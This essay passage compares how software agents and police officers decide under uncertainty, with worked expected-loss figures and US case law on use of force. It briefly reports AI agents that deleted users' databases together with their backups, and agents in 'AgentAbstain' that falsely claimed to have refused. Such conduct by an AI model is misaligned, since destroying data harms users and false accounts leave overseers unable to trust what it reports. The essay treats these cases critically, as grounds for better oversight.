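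Many acts need no approval if the agent can first make them reversible. It can save an email as a draft, move files to a folder that empties after 30 days, or try a change on a copy of the database. The earlier agent estimates a 50% chance that its user wants a table gone. Deleting a needed table is a loss of 100, and keeping a useless one is a loss of 5. Suppose interrupting the user is a loss of 1, making a backup is a loss of 0.2, and restoring a needed table from it is a loss of 1.

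| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Delete without a backup | 50 |
| Keep the table | 2.5 |
| Ask, then do what the user says | 1 |
| Back up, then delete | 0.7 |

An agent with a reliable backup doesn't need to ask. But if the backup fails 5% of the time, the last figure rises to about 3.2, which is worse than keeping the table. On these figures, backing up is better than asking only if the backup fails less than about 0.6% of the time. So the agent should test that it can restore the table before it deletes the original. The backup also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it, because the agents that destroyed Grigorev's and PocketOS's databases removed backups along with the data.

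A backup can't retract a secret that the agent has posted or recover a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn. An agent most needs a person's approval before irreversible acts like these.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Asking for approval works only if the person considers the request. In the off-switch example, a person who judges correctly makes deferring worth 6, but one who approves everything unread makes it worth −2, the same as acting without asking. If she reads a share r of the requests and approves the rest unread, deferring is worth

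6r − 2(1 − r) = 8r − 2

This is positive only if she reads more than a quarter of the requests. If she reads fewer, the machine would do better to switch itself off than to ask, even though she never makes a mistake on the ones she reads.

More requests can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose a user reads 20 requests a day carefully and approves the rest unread. If the agent sends 100 requests and five are dangerous, she catches one on average. If it sends only the 20 that seem riskiest, and these include four of the dangerous ones, she catches all four. The agent takes the fifth action without asking, but she would probably have approved it unread. With a safety check that interrupts as often as the one Waghmare and Sufi tested, even a user with a modest number of tasks could soon get more requests than she can read carefully.

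A developer can cut the number of requests to the user without lowering the standard for dangerous acts. The agent can look up facts itself, group related questions, and make small changes reversible so that they need no approval. A user could also approve a narrow type of action in advance, such as deleting temporary files that the agent created. "Tidy up the server" is too broad to approve this way. In each remaining request, the agent should say what will happen and whether anyone can undo it, so that the user can see why the request deserves attention.

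It would also help to measure how carefully people read the requests. If a user approves every request within a second, her approvals carry almost no information, and the operator should send fewer requests or have a second person review those for irreversible actions.

### When nobody answers

A user who doesn't reply when an agent asks to delete a table may be asleep, which is about as likely whether or not she needs the table. In Wald's terms, her silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it shouldn't change the agent's estimate of what she wants. An agent that treated silence as approval would go ahead with a deletion whenever a user missed its message.

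How long to wait depends on what the answer is worth and how soon it is likely to come. In the table example, an answer saves 2.5 compared with keeping the table. If the user has a 20% chance of replying in the next hour, keeping the job open until then is worth 0.5. The agent should do so if the loss from waiting is smaller than that, as it usually is when the agent can get on with other work. Once the user has probably gone to bed, the agent can finish the rest, leave the table in place and record the open question where she will see it.

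Waiting is riskier when something could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a disk is nearly full, with a 5% chance each hour of filling up, and a full disk would do 40 units of harm by stopping the shop. Each hour of waiting then has an expected harm of 2 units. Suppose the agent can remove the danger for a day by copying old files to another machine and then clearing them from the disk, and that doing so counts as 1 unit of harm. That equals the expected harm of waiting half an hour, so the agent should move the files immediately and ask about permanent deletion afterwards.

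If no reversible step is available, the agent should contact someone else with the authority to decide. The operator can prepare by naming a second contact and setting a fallback for each kind of task before the agent starts work. For most clean-up jobs, the fallback should be to leave things as they are. But an agent that controls a pump in a flooding building may have to act, because doing nothing could be the irreversible choice. The agent should state the deadline and the fallback in its first message, so that a user who reads it late knows what has already happened.

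## Judging the decision afterwards

An officer can be right to wait and still be injured. In the earlier example, where p is 20% and q is 30%, an officer who waits is attacked during the wait in 6 encounters out of 100. A reviewer who judged by results would blame him for those 6 decisions, although waiting was his best choice every time. If he instead shot at once, he would hit a real attacker in 20 encounters out of 100, and the same reviewer would clear him of recklessness in those 20, even though shooting was his worst choice every time.

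It takes many encounters, not just one, to show whether an officer's estimates are accurate. If he gave each of 100 men a 20% chance of being an attacker and 60 of them turned out to be attackers, his estimates would be far too low.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how likely that ending looked beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave volunteers evidence about a city that could pay for a precaution against a flood. In the group deciding in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Another group, acting as jurors after a flood, had the same evidence about the risk, but 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. Warning jurors about hindsight made no clear difference.

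The bias can work for or against someone who shoots. If the man had a gun, a reviewer will tend to think the danger was obvious and waiting would have been foolish. If he had a phone, the same reviewer may think anyone could have seen it was harmless.

### The reasonable officer on the scene

In 1984 a diabetic man named Dethorne Graham felt an insulin reaction coming on, and a friend drove him to a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice. Graham saw a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the friend's car while he checked what had happened in the shop. Connor learned that nothing had happened, but by then other officers had handcuffed Graham and he had a broken foot. The stop was meant to give Connor time to learn more, but the force used during it did lasting damage.

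Graham sued, and in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) the US Supreme Court set the standard that American courts still use. Courts must judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. They must also allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often have to make. In the earlier notation, p must be based on what the officer could have known, whatever the man turned out to be holding.

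Courts applying the standard disagreed about when the review should start. Most federal appeals courts considered the whole encounter, but the Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eighth Circuits looked only or mainly at the moment of threat, when the officer faced the danger that led him to shoot.

### Two seconds on a doorsill

On 28 April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a toll road near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes because the car he was driving had unpaid tolls. Barnes had no licence with him and said the car was a rental in his girlfriend's name. Felix said he smelled marijuana and told him to get out. The dashcam recorded what followed, and Fomby and Fomby (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, reproduce the trial court's timings:

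| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:45:43 | Felix tells Barnes to get out, and the door opens |
| 2:45:48 | The car's rear lights come on |
| About 2:45:49 | Felix draws his gun, and the car starts to move |
| About 2:45:50 | Felix is on the doorsill |
| 2:45:52 | Felix fires the first of two shots |
| 2:45:54 | The car stops |

Felix's head was above the roof, so he couldn't see inside when he fired. Barnes died at the scene. The trial court and the Fifth Circuit considered only the two seconds after Felix stepped onto the car. An officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, so Felix won.

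In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach. Courts must consider the whole encounter, although the moment of the shooting will often matter most. Earlier events can show whether an unclear movement was threatening or innocent. Considering them can also help the officer, as in *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), where officers shot a driver whose car was almost stationary. The Court upheld the shooting partly because he had just led the police on a chase at more than 100 miles an hour and was still trying to get away.

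Some invented figures show how a review's starting point can change its verdict. Suppose an officer on a moving car expects 50 units of harm if he holds on and 40 if he shoots, counting harm to the driver and other road users. If the review starts when he is already on the doorsill, he was right to shoot. If it starts just before he steps onto the car, the verdict also depends on whether he should have stepped on. With an even chance that the driver would stop once an officer jumped on, stepping on had an expected harm of 0.5 × 40 = 20. If letting the car go and calling for help had an expected harm of 5, stepping on was a mistake, although shooting was the less harmful option once he was on the car. If letting the car go had an expected harm of 30, stepping on was right.

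Justice Kavanaugh, in a concurring opinion that three other justices joined, gave reasons for the higher figure. A driver who flees a stop for a small offence may be hiding a serious one, the police may never find him again, and drivers are more likely to flee if they know that officers will let them go. Chases are dangerous too, and reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. But he called the danger of jumping onto a car "readily apparent". Against the higher figure, Felix at first had only a report of unpaid tolls, and the police already knew which car to look for.

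### Danger that the officer created

The Supreme Court did not decide whether an officer's own role in creating the danger counts against him. The lower courts had never considered Felix's step onto the car, so the justices left that question for another case. The Court had rejected a related rule in *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* in 2017. Under that rule, an officer's earlier violation of someone's rights could by itself make later force unlawful, even if the force was reasonable. *Mendez* didn't settle whether courts can consider bad tactics as one circumstance among others when judging whether force was reasonable.

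The appeals courts had disagreed about whether an officer's part in creating the danger matters when judging his use of force. Higginbotham (2025) sets out their positions in a footnote to *Barnes v. Felix*, the Fifth Circuit's second ruling in the case. The Sixth Circuit had held that force may be excessive if an officer unreasonably puts himself in harm's way. The Ninth treated an officer's tactics as relevant but not enough on their own. The Fourth had held that the officer's part in creating the danger was irrelevant.

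Felix won again in that second ruling. Higginbotham examined the step onto the doorsill, found that Felix had faced only bad options, and wrote that he "did exactly what he was trained to do". Because he found the step reasonable, the ruling doesn't settle what happens when an officer creates danger unreasonably. Higginbotham had written in 2024 that on a full review he would have found the shooting unconstitutional. Fox (2025) argues in *The Fifth Circuit v. The Framers* that if one judge can read the same facts both ways, a jury should decide. The argument is strong because the judges had ended the case without a trial. Barnes's mother asked the Supreme Court in February 2026 to hear the case again.

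Other courts have since applied the longer view. Keenan (2026), in *Margaret Byers v. Gordon Painter*, describes a mentally ill man in Virginia who held a hatchet at his side and backed away from two officers. He was about 25 feet away and looking over his shoulder when one officer opened fire, and the officer fired again as the man ran. The trial judge considered only the moment of the shooting and let the family's lawsuit go ahead. The Fourth Circuit considered the whole encounter and agreed, with one judge dissenting. At that stage the court had to accept the family's account unless the video contradicted it. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), the Eighth Circuit again refused to protect an officer named Bauer from a lawsuit over a shot from a launcher, and said it had not used the moment-of-threat rule the first time.

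In *Tuttle v. Gallegos* (Clement, 2026), the court considered the events leading up to the shooting, which helped the officer. Houston police raided a house in 2019 on a warrant that one of them, Gerald Goines, had obtained by inventing a drug purchase. A gunfight followed, and Officer Felipe Gallegos killed the couple who lived there. The court assumed that the woman had not been reaching for a wounded officer's gun, but still found that Gallegos could reasonably see her as a threat because he had just heard and seen his colleagues being shot. Judging Gallegos only on what he could have known is fair to him, but it means that someone has to review Goines's lie and the planning of the raid separately.

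An officer can also win in court without a finding that he decided well. Under qualified immunity, officers don't have to pay damages unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. Higginson (2026), in *Searles v. City of Houston*, describes an officer who told a man to show his hands and shot him before finishing the word "hands". The court granted the officer immunity because no earlier case was similar enough, and it did not decide whether the shot was reasonable.

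### The split-second excuse

James Fyfe, a New York police lieutenant who became a criminologist, wrote a 1986 essay criticising what he called the "split-second syndrome", which he said rests on three assumptions. The first is that no two encounters are alike, so nobody can lay down general principles for handling them. The second is that officers under stress are bound to make mistakes, so criticising them afterwards is unfair. The third is that a reviewer should ask only whether the person gave the officer cause to use force at the instant he used it.

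Fyfe objected that these assumptions excuse officers who rush into a situation and then have no time to think. Officers who find out what they can on the way and approach from behind cover will face fewer split-second decisions. Reaction-time experiments can help explain in court why an officer could not wait any longer, but not why he was standing in the open ten feet away.

Felix's lawyer made the main opposing argument, that an officer "doesn't lose his right to defend himself" because he made a mistake earlier. Critics of officers' tactics can also suffer from hindsight bias, since after any shooting someone can find an earlier point at which a different choice would have prevented it. Police1's *SCOTUS year in review* warns that one proposed reform, in which courts would start by presuming that force was unreasonable, would expose officers to lawsuits over good-faith decisions.

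The argument from self-defence is convincing about the last moment, because it would be cruel to tell an officer that he must let himself be killed because he parked in the wrong place. But a reviewer can accept that he had to shoot and still hold him responsible for how he approached the scene. The danger of hindsight is a reason to judge his tactics by what he knew and had learned in training at the time, as courts already judge the shot, rather than to ignore them. Officers often have more time to think when they choose their tactics than when they decide to shoot.

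Felix's case doesn't fit Fyfe's criticism perfectly, because stepping onto the doorsill was also a split-second decision, made within about a second of the car moving. The people who wrote his department's policy and trained him did have time to think, and they could have decided years earlier whether an officer should ever jump onto a moving car.

### Questions for a reviewer

A court has to decide whether an officer broke the law, but a police department or a software company usually wants to know whether the decision was good and what to change. The same five questions apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

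| Question | Evidence about an officer | Evidence about a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What was known? | Radio recordings, and camera footage up to the decision | The instruction, and everything the agent had read before it acted |
| Which holding actions were available? | A plan of the scene showing cover and distances, and where other officers were | The agent's permissions, and a test of whether the backup could be restored |
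| What could waiting have revealed? | Whether the man's hands were about to come into view, or another officer had a better angle | Whether the user was online, and whether usage records would have shown that someone needed the table |
| Who bore the risk? | Where the officers, the suspect and any bystanders were at each stage | What could have failed during the delay, and whose work depended on it |
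| Was there a stopping rule? | The plan agreed on the way, department policy and radio messages | The operator's settings, and any deadline and fallback the agent had stated |

Hindsight distorts the first question most. Investigators later found a loaded handgun under Barnes's seat, and the man in the Searles case also had a gun in the bag he was carrying. Neither discovery shows what the officer knew when he fired. A department can guard against hindsight bias by giving some reviewers the file without the outcome. They watch the footage up to the decision, write down their own estimate of p, say what they would have done, and only then learn what happened.

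Reviewers should be careful with explanations given afterwards. An officer may honestly misremember a few seconds of fear, and some of the agents in *AgentAbstain* falsely reported that they had refused. A log that a machine can't alter is better evidence than the machine's own account. A reviewer can also rerun the same agent in a copy of the situation a hundred times. If it deletes the table in 30 of those runs, the operator has a serious problem, even if the agent happened to ask first in the original incident.

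A reviewer who asks who bore the risk may find that a wait that looked prudent protected only the people waiting, as the police delay at Uvalde did. Waiting without a rule for when to stop is a fault even if the case ended well, because the good result then depended partly on luck.

### The waits that nobody reviews

Most successful waits leave almost no record. If officers wait in 1,000 encounters like the one at the start of this section, about 800 of the men are harmless and go home, and each may leave no more than a line in a call log. Sixty of the officers are attacked while they wait, and each attack produces a thick file. Someone who reads only those 60 files will conclude that waiting always fails. Shooting will seem to always fail if the reader sees only the files on harmless men shot by mistake, because those files leave out the attackers whom a quick shot stopped.

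Reviewing only disasters can also make an ordinary habit look like a cause. Suppose 45 of the 60 attacked officers had been standing without cover, and so had 705 of the other 940 officers. The share is 75% in both groups, so these figures are no evidence that standing in the open made an attack more likely, though it may well have made the injuries worse.

A department can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of calls, whatever the outcome, and comparing them with the disasters. Body cameras make this possible if the department keeps footage of calls where nothing happened. Software companies can do it more easily, because an agent can log every pause, question and backup. The log should include the user's answer, because if she says she still needs the table, the company has a record of a loss that asking prevented.
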